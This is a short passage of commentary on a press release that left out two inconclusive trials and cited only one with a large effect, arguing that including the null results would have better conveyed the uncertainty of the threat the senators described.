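One press release cannot show how often policy documents leave out null results, and the biotechnology commission had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. The omission in the press release also weakened the senators' argument that the government should prepare for a threat of uncertain size. Citing the two inconclusive trials alongside the one with a large effect would have shown how uncertain the threat was.
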